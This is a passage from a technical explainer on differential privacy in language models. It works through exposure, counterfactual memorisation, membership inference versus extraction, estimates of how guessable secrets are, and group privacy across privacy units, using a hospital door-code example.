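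$$\log_2 n - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where rank 1 means that the canary has a lower loss than every reference. A canary with rank 1 has an exposure of 10 bits, and one in the middle has about 1 bit. If the model has memorised nothing, the median exposure is about 1 but the mean is about 1.44, because the logarithm gives extra weight to lucky canaries. A mean exposure of 1.4 is therefore no sign of memorisation.

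To connect exposure with ε, Jagielski turns it into a membership test that answers "yes" for any text with a lower loss than the median canary. The test detects half the canaries. Let $r$ be the share of references for which it raises a false alarm. Pure differential privacy requires $0.5 \le e^{\varepsilon} r$, and the median canary's exposure is about $\log_2(1/r)$, so

$$\text{median exposure} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\ln 2}.$$

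At ε = 2 this is 3.9 bits, or a rank of about 69 among 1,024 references. The formula assumes that each canary occurs once and that the sample is large enough for chance not to matter. It limits only the median, so a single canary can still rank first by luck.

Exposure measures rank, and a high rank does not require a high probability. A model might give each correct digit of the six-digit code a probability of 0.11 and each wrong digit slightly less than 0.1. Plain sampling would then produce the code only 1.8 times in a million, compared with once in a million by chance. But the code would rank first among the million candidates, and greedy decoding would produce it every time. *Beyond Indistinguishability* therefore measures extraction with the best decoder for each text, under which a token's probability can be as high as one divided by its rank. The game of Che and colleagues also covers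 this case, because the attacker may inspect the model's probabilities and submit the top-ranked code.

### Counterfactual memorisation

To separate memorised text from text that is merely predictable, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models trained with a text $x$ and models trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[L(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'), x)\big].$$

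Here $L$ scores how well the model predicts $x$, and $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) takes the averages over both the choice of subset and the randomness of training. If the score is the average probability of the correct digit, and the patient's message raises it from 0.1 to 0.9, the counterfactual memorisation of the code is 0.8.

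Estimating this takes many models, and the original experiments used 400, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). High-scoring texts tended to be unusual ones, such as passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual text.

Nobody can work out counterfactual memorisation from one released model, however many queries they send. Suppose one hospital's model learned the code 493027 from the patient's message, while another hospital's model learned it from a separate register of key safes. The two models could be identical. Counterfactual memorisation is high for the first, because training without the message would remove the code, but zero for the second, where it would change nothing. Che and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which also applies to the success of membership tests.

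Differential privacy limits the measure if the score lies between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be the average score without the record and $b$ the average with it. Pure ε-differential privacy gives $b \le e^{\varepsilon}a$. One minus the score is also a computation on the model, so $1-a \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-b)$. The difference $b-a$ is largest when both inequalities become equalities, at $a = 1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and $b = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. Therefore

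$$|\text{mem}(x)| \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} = \tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

For an (ε, δ) guarantee, the cap becomes $\delta + (1-\delta)\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. Che and colleagues prove this cap for both replacing and removing the record, and construct a procedure that reaches it. The next table compares the limits on the three kinds of measurement under pure differential privacy.

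| ε | Largest factor for the probability of emission | Highest median exposure | Cap on counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 bits | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.9 bits | 0.76 |
| 4 | 55 | 6.8 bits | 0.96 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 12.5 bits | 0.9993 |

At ε = 2, a record can raise the average score from 0.12 to as much as 0.88. At ε = 4, the cap is close to 1, the highest possible score, so it excludes almost nothing.

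The cap is so high because it has to hold for every starting score. If the score is the probability of emitting the complete door code and starts at one in a million, the factor $e^2$ limits the increase to 6.4 in a million, while the cap alone would allow an increase of 0.76.

The full trade-off curve again gives a lower cap than a single pair of ε and δ. For Gaussian noise the cap is $2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$, which is 0.13 for the mechanism in the earlier example (ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so μ = 0.33).

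Testers most often use loss as the score, but loss has no upper limit. Che and colleagues show that counterfactual memorisation measured by raw loss can be arbitrarily large under any fixed ε. If the tester caps the loss at $M$, counterfactual memorisation is at most $M\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$.

### Whether differential privacy prevents extraction

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong argue that neither differential privacy nor safety from extraction implies the other. Differential privacy limits how much a record changes the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. If a message raises a phrase's probability from 90% to 91%, the message's presence in the training data is hard to detect, but anyone can extract the phrase. If it raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its presence is easy to detect, but the phrase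 is hard to extract. Liu et al. propose calling a model's interface (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain any protected sequence of l tokens.

Their formal proof compares two upper bounds. The first limits an attacker's advantage in a membership test to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ again. The other is the odds-form limit on guessing a secret with baseline κ. They conclude that differential privacy fails to control extraction when the limit on guessing exceeds the limit on membership advantage, which happens if

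$$\kappa > \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{3e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At ε = 2 this threshold is 30%. With κ = 40%, for example, the limit is 76% for membership and 83% for extraction.

This comparison does not establish the conclusion, because a higher upper bound does not show that any attack succeeds more often. The two figures are also on different scales, since 76% is an advantage over random guessing and 83% is a success rate. At even odds, a 76% advantage means an 88% success rate, which is higher than 83%. The theorem for the opposite direction compares the same bounds and has the same weakness.

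But the conclusion is right, and a well-known quotation is enough to show it. Suppose a patient writes "To be, or not to be, that is the question" in a message. A capable model can complete the line from the first few words, even if the hospital never trained it on patient messages. A training process that ignores the messages satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, yet a tester would extract the quotation almost every time. Conversely, if the hospital published only a list of the patients whose messages it used, the list would reveal membership completely, but nobody could extract a door code from it.

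Che and colleagues' reply, that a private yet extractable text must have had a high baseline, follows from their extraction theorem. Shakespeare's line fits, but for other texts the force of the reply depends on how high the baseline must have been. If an attacker succeeds more than half the time, the baseline must have been above $e^{-\varepsilon}/2$, which is 6.8% at ε = 2 and 0.9% at ε = 4, but only about one in 6,000 at ε = 8. Above ε ≈ 13.1, even the one-in-a-million baseline of a random six-digit code exceeds this threshold. The reply is reassuring when ε is small, but at large ε, though still true, it no longer means that the secret was easy to guess.

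The two papers also address different harms. A model that quotes Shakespeare reveals nothing about the patient. *Beyond Indistinguishability* covers copyright as well, and a limit relative to the baseline is the wrong kind for that purpose, because a publisher may object when a model recites a famous book even if readers could easily have continued the passage themselves.

For private text, Che and colleagues' reply seems the more useful of the two, and an experiment in *Beyond Indistinguishability* gives it some support. After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Enron emails, the training emails were generally only a little easier to extract than emails the model had not seen, so much of the apparent extraction was probably predictable text. According to both papers, the baseline is hard to estimate for natural language, and without an estimate the hospital cannot get a number from the limit.

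### Membership without extraction

Tests on models trained without differential privacy also show that membership inference and extraction are separate risks. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 140 million parameters for one pass over about seven million web texts. To attack it, they trained 128 reference models on different random halves of a larger pool of texts and measured how the loss on each text differed between models trained on it and models that were not.

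Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues then computed the probability that the model, given a 50-token prefix from each text, would correctly produce the next 50 tokens. Even the most vulnerable of the 713 had only about a one in 100,000 chance of extraction per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

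These results are compatible because a membership test detects relative changes in a passage's probability. If training raises the probability of a 50-token passage from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$, the thousandfold increase may reveal that the passage was in the training data, but an attacker would still need around a billion samples to see the model produce it. The model was small, though, and was trained on each text only once. Larger models reproduce more of their training data, so the gap between detecting a passage and extracting it may be narrower for them.

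The membership results also varied between runs. The attack's chance of recognising a given member had an average standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and for many texts the chance was close to one half. A different random seed or target model could therefore change whether the attack identified the same text as a member.

Earlier studies found that texts with a strong membership signal were easier to extract. *Beyond Indistinguishability* offers a plausible explanation. Scores from membership tests that use the model's raw loss, which reflects how probable the text is, correlate well with extraction. Other tests correct for the difficulty of the text, for instance by comparing the loss with that of a reference model. Their scores measure the relative change and correlate less strongly with extraction.

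A model can have a high memorisation score for a secret that is provably hard to extract. Suppose that for a 20-digit number, a model splits its probability equally between the correct digit and one random decoy at each position. The probability of each correct digit is then 0.5 instead of 0.1, so counterfactual memorisation is 0.4. But about a million numbers remain equally likely, so a single guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Che and colleagues planted secrets of this type in Pythia-410m, each hidden among 256 candidates. A loss-based test separated the secrets perfectly from unseen text, but with 16 guesses per secret the researchers recovered only one of the 16 secrets, the number expected from chance. They also show that someone who controls how a model is trained or served can build a release that passes loss-based audits and still leaks a secret.

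### Protection against reconstruction alone

If membership and reconstruction are separate risks, a developer might want to prevent only reconstruction and add less noise. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2026) propose a definition for this purpose in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*. They distinguish extractable memorisation, where an attacker can recover training data from the model, from informational memorisation, where the model merely contains a lot of information about the data.

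In their example, each record is a string of random bits, and the release shows whether the two bits in each consecutive pair are equal. A 40-bit record therefore has 20 published answers. Anyone who holds a complete record can easily establish membership by checking it against each row's answers, because a random outsider's record has only about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting a given row. But each individual bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and about a million versions of each record remain possible.

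The proposed definition compares the real training set $S$ with a fresh set $T$ from the same population. The attacker sees the release and outputs a candidate $z$. An algorithm is Bayesian extraction-safe if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[z \text{ reconstructs part of } S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[z \text{ reconstructs part of } T] + \delta.$$

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a population of images in which every large sample contains the Mona Lisa. An attacker who "reconstructs" it has achieved nothing, because the painting would be in $T$ too. In the hospital's data, a stock phrase such as "thank you for your help" would also occur in a fresh set of messages, but the sentence with the patient's door code almost certainly would not. The attacker is uncertain about both the population and the training set, and the probabilities average over both.

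The definition becomes harder to satisfy when attackers have outside knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues consider tables of random bits, with one row per person, and an algorithm that publishes the average of each column. Publishing exact averages is safe against an attacker who knows nothing about the individual rows and is trying to recover one almost exactly. But an attacker who knows every row but one can subtract the known rows and recover the last. Adding noise to the averages prevents this, under a version of the definition that ignores successes where the attacker already knew too much about the row.

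This protection can require much less data than differential privacy. To publish useful averages under differential privacy, the number of rows has to exceed roughly the square root of the number of columns. The new definition has no such requirement for these tables, but it lets attackers find out who is in the data. That may be acceptable for the key-safe message, since it is no secret that patients write to their hospital, but at an HIV clinic, being in the data reveals the diagnosis. Kaplan and colleagues prove their result for averages of random tables, so the hospital cannot yet replace DP-SGD with it when training a language model.

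## Estimating how guessable a text was without the model

The extraction theorem limits an attacker's chance of success to $1-f(\kappa)$. The hospital can compute the trade-off curve $f$ from its training settings. The baseline κ is harder to estimate, because it depends on the secret, the words around it and whatever else the attacker has read. Under pure differential privacy, the limit is proportional to κ when κ is small. An estimate of κ that is 100 times too low therefore makes the limit 100 times too low, the same error as understating ε by 4.6.

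A patient might write the random door code, the surname of a neighbour whose first name the attacker knows, and the closing phrase "thank you for your help". The baselines for the surname and the phrase are invented but plausible.

| Secret | Baseline κ, one guess | Min-entropy | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six random digits | 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 7.4 in a million | 0.3% |
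| Surname after a known first name | 2% | 5.6 bits | 15% | 99.97% |
| Closing phrase | 40% | 1.3 bits | 92% | 99.98% |

The limit for the closing phrase is useless, but revealing the phrase would do no harm. The surname is more of a problem because it is private and fairly easy to guess.

Surnames, unlike random codes, are not equally likely, so κ is the share of the most common one, however many rare surnames exist. Context can raise κ. If the neighbour is called Siobhan, for example, Irish surnames become more likely. If another patient also wrote about "Siobhan Murphy at number 12", κ is close to 1 for an attacker who has read that message. Che and colleagues count all such knowledge in κ, but concede that this only moves the difficulty to estimating κ when records are strongly correlated.

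Sometimes the prompt contains clues to the target. Given the prompt "Siobhan Murphy, email:", a model can produce a correct address from the name and a common provider, even if the address was not in its training data. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examines such leaks in 32 languages and attributes them mainly to overlap between prompt and target. It proposes testing for memorisation only with prompts that reveal little of the target. This is sensible for measuring memorisation, but a real attacker will use every available clue, and the neighbour may not care whether a correct address was memorised or guessed. For the extraction limit, κ should therefore account for such clues.

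### Counting candidates and counting words

The simplest estimate treats all candidates as equally likely. It is exact for the door code if the digits are random and the attacker knows nothing about the manufacturer, but it greatly overestimates how hard ordinary text is to guess. *Beyond Indistinguishability* notes that a text of $\ell$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ has a min-entropy of at most $\ell\log_2|V|$ bits, and that it reaches this maximum only if every string is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the estimate gives any five-token text 78 bits, so it rates "Thank you for your help" as hard to guess as five tokens of gibberish.

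A less crude estimate assumes that each token is drawn independently, with a probability equal to its frequency. Under Zipf's law, for example, the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/r, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 words the most common word makes up 8.8% of all text. The most likely five-word text is then that word repeated five times, with a probability of about one in 190,000. Because κ is the probability of the most likely candidate, the method gives every five-word secret this same κ, whatever words come before it, a value about 77,000 times too low for the closing phrase.

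### Using a model that never saw the text

A language model trained without the protected text predicts much better, because it uses grammar and context. The hospital could give such a reference model the words before the secret and see what probability it assigns to each continuation.

A suitable model is hard to find. A general model can predict how people end messages, but not that the hospital's key safes have codes beginning with 49, so its κ for the door code would be a hundred times too low for an attacker who has read the other messages. A model trained on all those other messages would have learned the pattern, but the hospital would need a separate model for every record it wanted to assess. A public model's training data may include the protected text, which would make κ too high. Che and colleagues could not check for this because they did not have the pretraining data of the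 models they used.

κ is the best chance any guesser has, so a reference model gives only a lower bound on it, even with ideal training data. If a model guesses 5% of surnames correctly, κ is at least 5%, but a stronger model might manage 8%. *Beyond Indistinguishability* therefore recommends using min-entropies from such priors only as a rough reference when deciding how much attacker effort to plan for.

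### Codes, passwords and names

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, compared three kinds of secret, each with a different type of prior. They used a uniform prior for random nine-digit codes and a Zipf prior for nine-digit passwords (people have used 123456789 about 43 million times). For names in the Enron emails, they collected the names that occurred in 500 passages and used GPT-2 to score how well each name fitted each passage.

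They then asked which ε would keep an attacker's advantage at or below 5% even for the likeliest secret of each kind, with δ = 10⁻⁵. Ignoring δ, the odds form of the bound limits this advantage (the share of the possible gain over the baseline) to

$$\frac{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\kappa}{1+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\kappa},$$

so it is possible to work backwards from their results to the κ that each prior implies.

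| Secret | Implied κ of the likeliest secret | Largest ε for an advantage of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit code | 1 in a billion | 17.8 |
| Name in an Enron email | about 0.5% | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password | about 19% | 0.25 |

The codes and the passwords have the same length and format. A developer who treated the passwords as random digits would accept ε = 17.8, but at that value the bound doesn't protect the most popular password.

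The figure for names is probably too optimistic. Swanberg and colleagues describe normalising GPT-2's perplexities, and perplexity is a per-token average (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities). Suppose one name makes a 20-token sentence a million times more probable than another name does. If the perplexity covers the whole sentence, the two perplexities differ only by a factor of two. Normalising them makes the names look far more equally likely than they are under GPT-2's own probabilities, which lowers κ. In a passage that strongly suggests one name, the real baseline could be much higher than 0.5%, and the safe ε much lower than 2.37.

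The researchers also attacked trained models, including n-gram models, which predict each character from the few before it. In the n-gram experiment, the attacker knew the first eight digits of a secret and had to find the ninth, which the researchers drew from a scaled-down version of one of the three priors. They trained 2,000 models for each combination of prior and privacy level. At ε = 1, the attack recovered 38.0% of the digits drawn from the password prior and 52.5% of those drawn from the name prior. Swanberg and colleagues compare these rates with 10% for uniform guessing and conclude that secrets are more vulnerable when their possible values are not equally likely.

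The 10% baseline is right only if all ten candidates are equally likely. If their frequencies follow the plain form of Zipf's law, someone who always names the most common candidate is right 34% of the time without any model, so guessing probably accounts for much of the 38%. The results at ε = 10 support this, since the attack on names barely did better than guessing even with this weaker guarantee.

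A second experiment used GPT-2, fine-tuned with DP-SGD on 100 canaries. Each canary consisted of two newly created tokens, an identifier and a secret, with ten possible tokens for the secret. The attacker combined the model's probabilities with the prior and picked the likeliest secret. This attack did much worse than the idealised attacker at ε = 10, although it came close at ε = 1 and ε = 100. The researchers suggest that an attacker who has only the final weights misses what the model learned early in training and later forgot.

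A bound is also less useful when the fact is easy to guess. In another test, Swanberg and colleagues generated census-like records from a statistical model, so they knew the prior exactly, and published noisy tables of them at ε = 1. Guessing a person's sex from the prior was right for 56% of records. The attack on the tables was right for 65%, and the upper bound, at 95% confidence, was 84%.

### Surprisal and min-entropy

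With a reference model, it is tempting to look up the probability of the text the patient actually wrote and call the text safe if that probability is small. This measures surprisal. For a secret $z$ after a context $c$,

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p(z \mid c), \qquad H_\infty = -\log_2 \max_{z'} p(z' \mid c).$$

No text is more probable than the most likely one, so the surprisal of the actual text is at least the min-entropy $H_\infty$, and it can be much higher. Suppose 90% of patients end their messages with the same phrase and the other 10% are spread evenly over 1,000 different endings. Each unusual ending has a probability of one in 10,000 and a surprisal of 13.3 bits. At ε = 2 and a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, a secret needs 12.9 bits, so the unusual endings pass if measured by surprisal. But the min-entropy of an ending is only 0.15 bits, because anyone who guesses the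 common phrase is right 90% of the time.

This guess would be wrong for a patient with an unusual ending, but the extraction theorem averages over all the secrets a patient might have written, so it does not give that patient a separate limit based on how rare their text turned out to be. If a tester kept only the unusual endings, an attacker who knew this would have 1,000 equally likely candidates, or 10.0 bits, which is still below the threshold. Averaging the surprisal over all patients does not solve the problem either, because the average is 1.5 bits, about ten times the min-entropy.

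### Searching for the likeliest completion

Calculating the min-entropy requires finding the most likely completion, which greedy decoding can miss. Suppose that after "thank you for your", a model gives "kind" a probability of 0.5 and "patience" 0.4. The most likely next token after "kind" is "help", with a probability of 0.3, and after "patience" it is a full stop, with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "kind help", which has a probability of 0.15, even though "patience" followed by a full stop has a probability of 0.36.

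Che and colleagues use a search that can prove it has found the most probable completion. No completion can be more probable than its own beginning, so the search extends the most probable unfinished beginning at each step and stops when a finished completion is at least as probable as every unfinished beginning. In the example, it first extends "kind" and finds a completion with probability 0.15. Since "patience" alone has probability 0.4, the search must extend that too, and it finds a completion with probability 0.36. All other first tokens together have probability 0.1, so no completion that starts with one of them can be more probable. For two-token completions, κ is therefore exactly 36%.

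For a list of $m$ guesses, the search keeps the best $m$ completions and adds up their probabilities. Che and colleagues compared the search with complete enumeration on small artificial distributions. Each finished search gave the exact answer, and each interrupted one gave a range that contained the exact answer.

The search often doesn't need to finish to give a useful bound. For six random digits, finishing would mean extending all 111,111 beginnings of up to five digits. But after 1,111 extensions, every remaining beginning has four digits and a probability of one in 10,000, so κ is at most one in 10,000. That is 13.3 bits, which is more than the 12.9 bits in the earlier example.

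The result is exact only for the model that supplies the probabilities. If that model's training data contained no code beginning with 49, the κ found by the search will be too low for anyone who has read the other messages. Che and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by drawing the secrets from the reference model, which the hospital can do for canaries but not for its patients' messages.

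### Canaries that anyone could guess

Che and colleagues tested how much the choice between surprisal and min-entropy matters in an audit. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m with a guarantee of ε = 4. The canaries were short texts sampled from the model before fine-tuning. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly likely tokens dominate, to make some canaries more predictable than others. For one guess and a tolerated risk of 10%, the threshold was 9.09 bits.

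One sweep used 240 canaries and the other used 120. Surprisal wrongly placed 140 of the 240 and 58 of the 120 above the threshold, while the certified search showed that they were below it. The search found the exact κ for 80–87% of the canaries. It did not finish for the rest, but it proved an upper limit on κ low enough to put them above the threshold.

The researchers then tried to guess the canaries with the original model, which had never seen them. In the private model's sweep, it reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold, which is consistent with 26 of 81 in a sweep of 120, and none of the 39 above it. With only 39 canaries, the true rate above the threshold could be as high as 7.4%, at 95% confidence. The sweep for a second model, which the researchers had made leaky on purpose, showed the same pattern, with 46.7% reproduced below the threshold and none of the 58 above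 it.

The privately trained model reproduced no canaries, not even those the original model guessed. A tester looking only at the private model's output might have concluded that all the canaries were hard to guess. But an attacker with a copy of the original model could have guessed about a third of the canaries below the threshold.

Extracting a guessable canary therefore does not refute a claim of differential privacy. Under Che and colleagues' condition for audits, an extraction rate contradicts the claimed guarantee only if it exceeds $1-f(\kappa)$. For a canary with a baseline of 32%, pure differential privacy with ε = 4 permits an extraction rate of up to 98.8%, so almost no result could contradict the claim. If a tester estimates the rate from a limited number of canaries, the lower end of the rate's confidence interval must exceed $1-f(\kappa)$.

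Random canaries make a much stronger test. Suppose the tester plants 100 messages with independent six-digit codes and allows one guess for each. At ε = 4, an attacker's chance of recovering even one of them is at most 0.55%, so a single success would be strong evidence that the claim is false. This is a good reason to use random digits in audits. They are a poor guide to the risk for surnames and diagnoses, though, because κ for those is so much higher. (Membership tests do not depend on κ in this way.)

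### Completing text that was not in the training data

A reference model is meant to show what an attacker could produce if the protected text had been left out of training. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that leaving a text out is harder than it sounds. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every training document. Whenever greedy decoding produced the next 25 tokens exactly, they deleted that 50-token sequence wherever it occurred in the data. Then they trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

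The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When a stricter filter also deleted passages that shared only a shorter run of tokens with a sequence, the figure fell to about 1%. Both percentages are shares of the sequences that the original model could complete, not of all text.

Some of the surviving completions were simple patterns such as counting, which a model can continue without memorising them. Others came from near-duplicates or short overlapping passages that the filter missed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the procedure with the open model OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text has a high κ and is usually harmless. The hospital's equivalent would be a standard confidentiality notice at the end of each message.

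Near-duplicates are more worrying in private data. Suppose the patient's daughter has also written to the hospital and given the code as "493 027", with a space. An exact filter would delete the patient's sentence and leave the daughter's. A reference model trained on the remaining messages might then complete the patient's sentence correctly, giving a κ close to 1. That value is right for an attacker who has read the daughter's message, but far too high for one who knows only the patient's wording. The hospital has to decide which attacker it is considering before it can choose which messages the reference model may be trained on.

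Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets to teach a model a text that none of the examples contained. One method used many short fragments of the target, each below the length that a filter would catch. Models trained on these datasets completed six chosen texts, even though a standard check for overlapping passages would not have found those texts in the data. Building such a dataset requires knowing the target in advance, so a dataset is unlikely to teach a model a door code this way by accident. But the result shows that a search for matching strings cannot establish that κ is low, since the remaining records can jointly reveal a text that none of them contains.

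## Repeated text and the unit of privacy

The daughter's message also contains the code, so it affects the privacy guarantee as well as the baseline. An attacker who has not read it still starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code, but leaving out only the patient's message no longer removes the code from the data. Bounding that attacker's chance therefore requires a comparison with a model trained without any message that contains the code.

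Private facts recur for ordinary reasons. Email replies quote the original message, friends give the same phone number in several chats, and staff copy notes from one file to another. Suppose the code occurs in ten texts at the hospital. The patient sent it in four messages of one conversation, the daughter sent it twice in another, and a nurse wrote it in four handover notes, one of which ended up in a neighbour's file by mistake.

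### What ten copies do to epsilon and delta

Let $D_0$ be the dataset without any of the $k$ records that contain the code, and add these records one at a time to get $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_k$. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

$$\Pr[A(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_{k-1}) \in S] + \delta.$$

Applying the same inequality to the probability on the right gives $e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_{k-2}) \in S] + \delta(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. After $k$ steps the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the terms with δ form a geometric series:

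$$\Pr[A(D_k) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_0) \in S] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

This result is called group privacy. For ε = 2, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ten copies, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and δ grows to about 0.008. Multiplying a baseline of one in a million by 485 million gives more than 1, so the bound no longer limits the attacker's chance of guessing the code.

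A longer secret would still have some protection. With one guess and a tolerated risk of 1%, a secret that occurs once needs 9.5 bits of min-entropy. Che and colleagues note that $k$ copies raise the ε term in this requirement to $k\varepsilon\log_2 e$. For ten copies, this brings the total to 35.5 bits. Allowing for δ raises it to 37.6 bits, or twelve random digits, because δ alone uses three quarters of the tolerated 1%. Each further copy multiplies δ by about 7.4. At thirteen copies δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee is empty however long the secret is.

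### Better accounting for copies

Much of this deterioration comes from knowing only one pair of ε and δ. The function $1-f$ turns an attacker's chance of success without a record into the highest possible chance with it, so applying it $k$ times covers $k$ copies. For Gaussian noise, each application adds μ inside the formula, and the limit becomes

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+k\mu\big).$$

The Gaussian mechanism with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ has μ = 0.33, so ten copies give μ = 3.3. An attacker then has at most a 7.3% chance of guessing the six-digit code. This is poor protection, but the single (ε, δ) pair guaranteed none. To keep the risk at 1%, a secret needs 26.7 bits instead of 37.6.

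DP-SGD trains on random batches, which allows a more exact calculation. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) derives the exact guarantee from the random number of copies in each batch, assuming an attacker who sees the model after every step. If each step uses 1% of the records, two or more of the ten copies appear in the same batch in only about 0.4% of steps. In the other steps, the code contributes at most one clipped gradient.

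In a test with 2,000 steps and δ fixed at 10⁻⁶, calculating the guarantee for groups directly gave an ε that grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, even when it reached about 50. The usual method, which applies a general lemma to the guarantee for one record, made ε grow exponentially. With a noise multiplier of 1, a standard software library using this method reported an infinite ε for nine or more copies. So a hospital that knows its training settings should calculate the guarantee for groups directly rather than derive it from a published ε.

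Pure differential privacy caps counterfactual memorisation at $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ for one copy of a text, and replacing ε with $k\varepsilon$ would suggest a cap of $\tanh(k\varepsilon/2)$ for $k$ copies. At ε = 1 and two copies, that cap is 0.762. To reach it, the average score would have to rise from 0.119 without the text to 0.881 with two copies.

But the guarantee also applies to the dataset with one copy. The first copy can raise the score from 0.119 to at most 0.324. The second cannot then raise it to 0.881, because one minus the score may shrink by a factor of at most $e$, which stops the score at 0.751. The total gain is 0.632. Che and colleagues prove that no other starting score does better, and that the exact cap for an even number of copies is

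$$1-e^{-k\varepsilon/2}.$$

For an odd number of copies $k$, the exact cap is $1-2e^{-(k-1)\varepsilon/2}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. A procedure that publishes the number of copies plus suitable noise reaches the cap for every $k$. Simulating this procedure with two copies gave a measured value of 0.631. The improvement matters mainly for small ε, since the exact cap is 0.99995 at ε = 2 with ten copies.

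### Sequence, document or user

How strongly the guarantee protects the code depends on how many protected records contain it, and that number depends on the privacy unit. A patient who writes the code five times in one message has still put it in only one record. The next table shows the same guarantee, ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for four possible units, assuming that the ten texts fall into ten different sequences.

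| What counts as one record | Records with the code | Limit on guessing it, from ε and δ | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of tokens | 10 | none | 7.3% |
| A document (one conversation or one note) | 6 | 16% | 0.28% |
| A user (all text by one author) | 3 | 0.04% | 0.008% |
| A patient's file | 2 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

With documents as the unit, the patient's four messages count once, but each of the nurse's notes still counts separately. With users as the unit, the code is in three records, one each for the patient, the daughter and the nurse. With patient files as the unit, the patient's file contains every occurrence of the code except the one in the misplaced note, which is in the neighbour's file. No unit in the table confines the code to a single record, and the hospital can't know that the neighbour's file contains the code unless somebody looks for it.

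A chronic illness is harder to protect than a code because a patient may mention it repeatedly. If a patient with HIV mentions the treatment in sixty messages, a guarantee for single sequences or documents implies almost nothing about all sixty together. A user-level guarantee covers all sixty, but not the doctor's replies.

*VaultGemma*'s privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences, so the number of records a document contributes depends on how the training text was sampled and split. The developers drew documents from better sources more often, and *VaultGemma* reports that one document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. Each repeat counts as a separate record. If a short document enters seven times, each time within a single sequence, group privacy raises the published ε of 2 to 14 and δ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The guarantee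 is weaker for a long document, because the software splits it into several sequences.

Small units also protect people unequally. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 2 records per sender in the Enron emails and a maximum of 5,049. A guarantee for single emails gives practically no formal protection to anything that the busiest sender mentioned in every email.

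### Does private text have boundaries?

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that no choice of unit solves this problem, because private information in text has no natural boundaries. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's question and his message to Charlie. Removing Alice and Bob's whole conversation still leaves the message to Charlie, which is in a conversation Alice never took part in.

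People also write about others who contribute no text to the data. Brown et al. found that an Enron employee had emailed his wife's Social Security number to a colleague. A guarantee for the employee's text happens to cover the number, but only if the colleague doesn't repeat it.

Brown and colleagues object to group privacy because the guarantee weakens as more people share a secret, even though the secret may be just as sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before publication. If each of them had mentioned a source's name and the guarantee were ε = 2 per user, the combined ε would be above 600. Protecting each secret as a unit would be ideal, but someone would have to find every passage that refers to it, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it avoids that work. Brown and colleagues conclude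 that developers should train language models on text intended for the public, and adapt them to private text only for the user who owns it.

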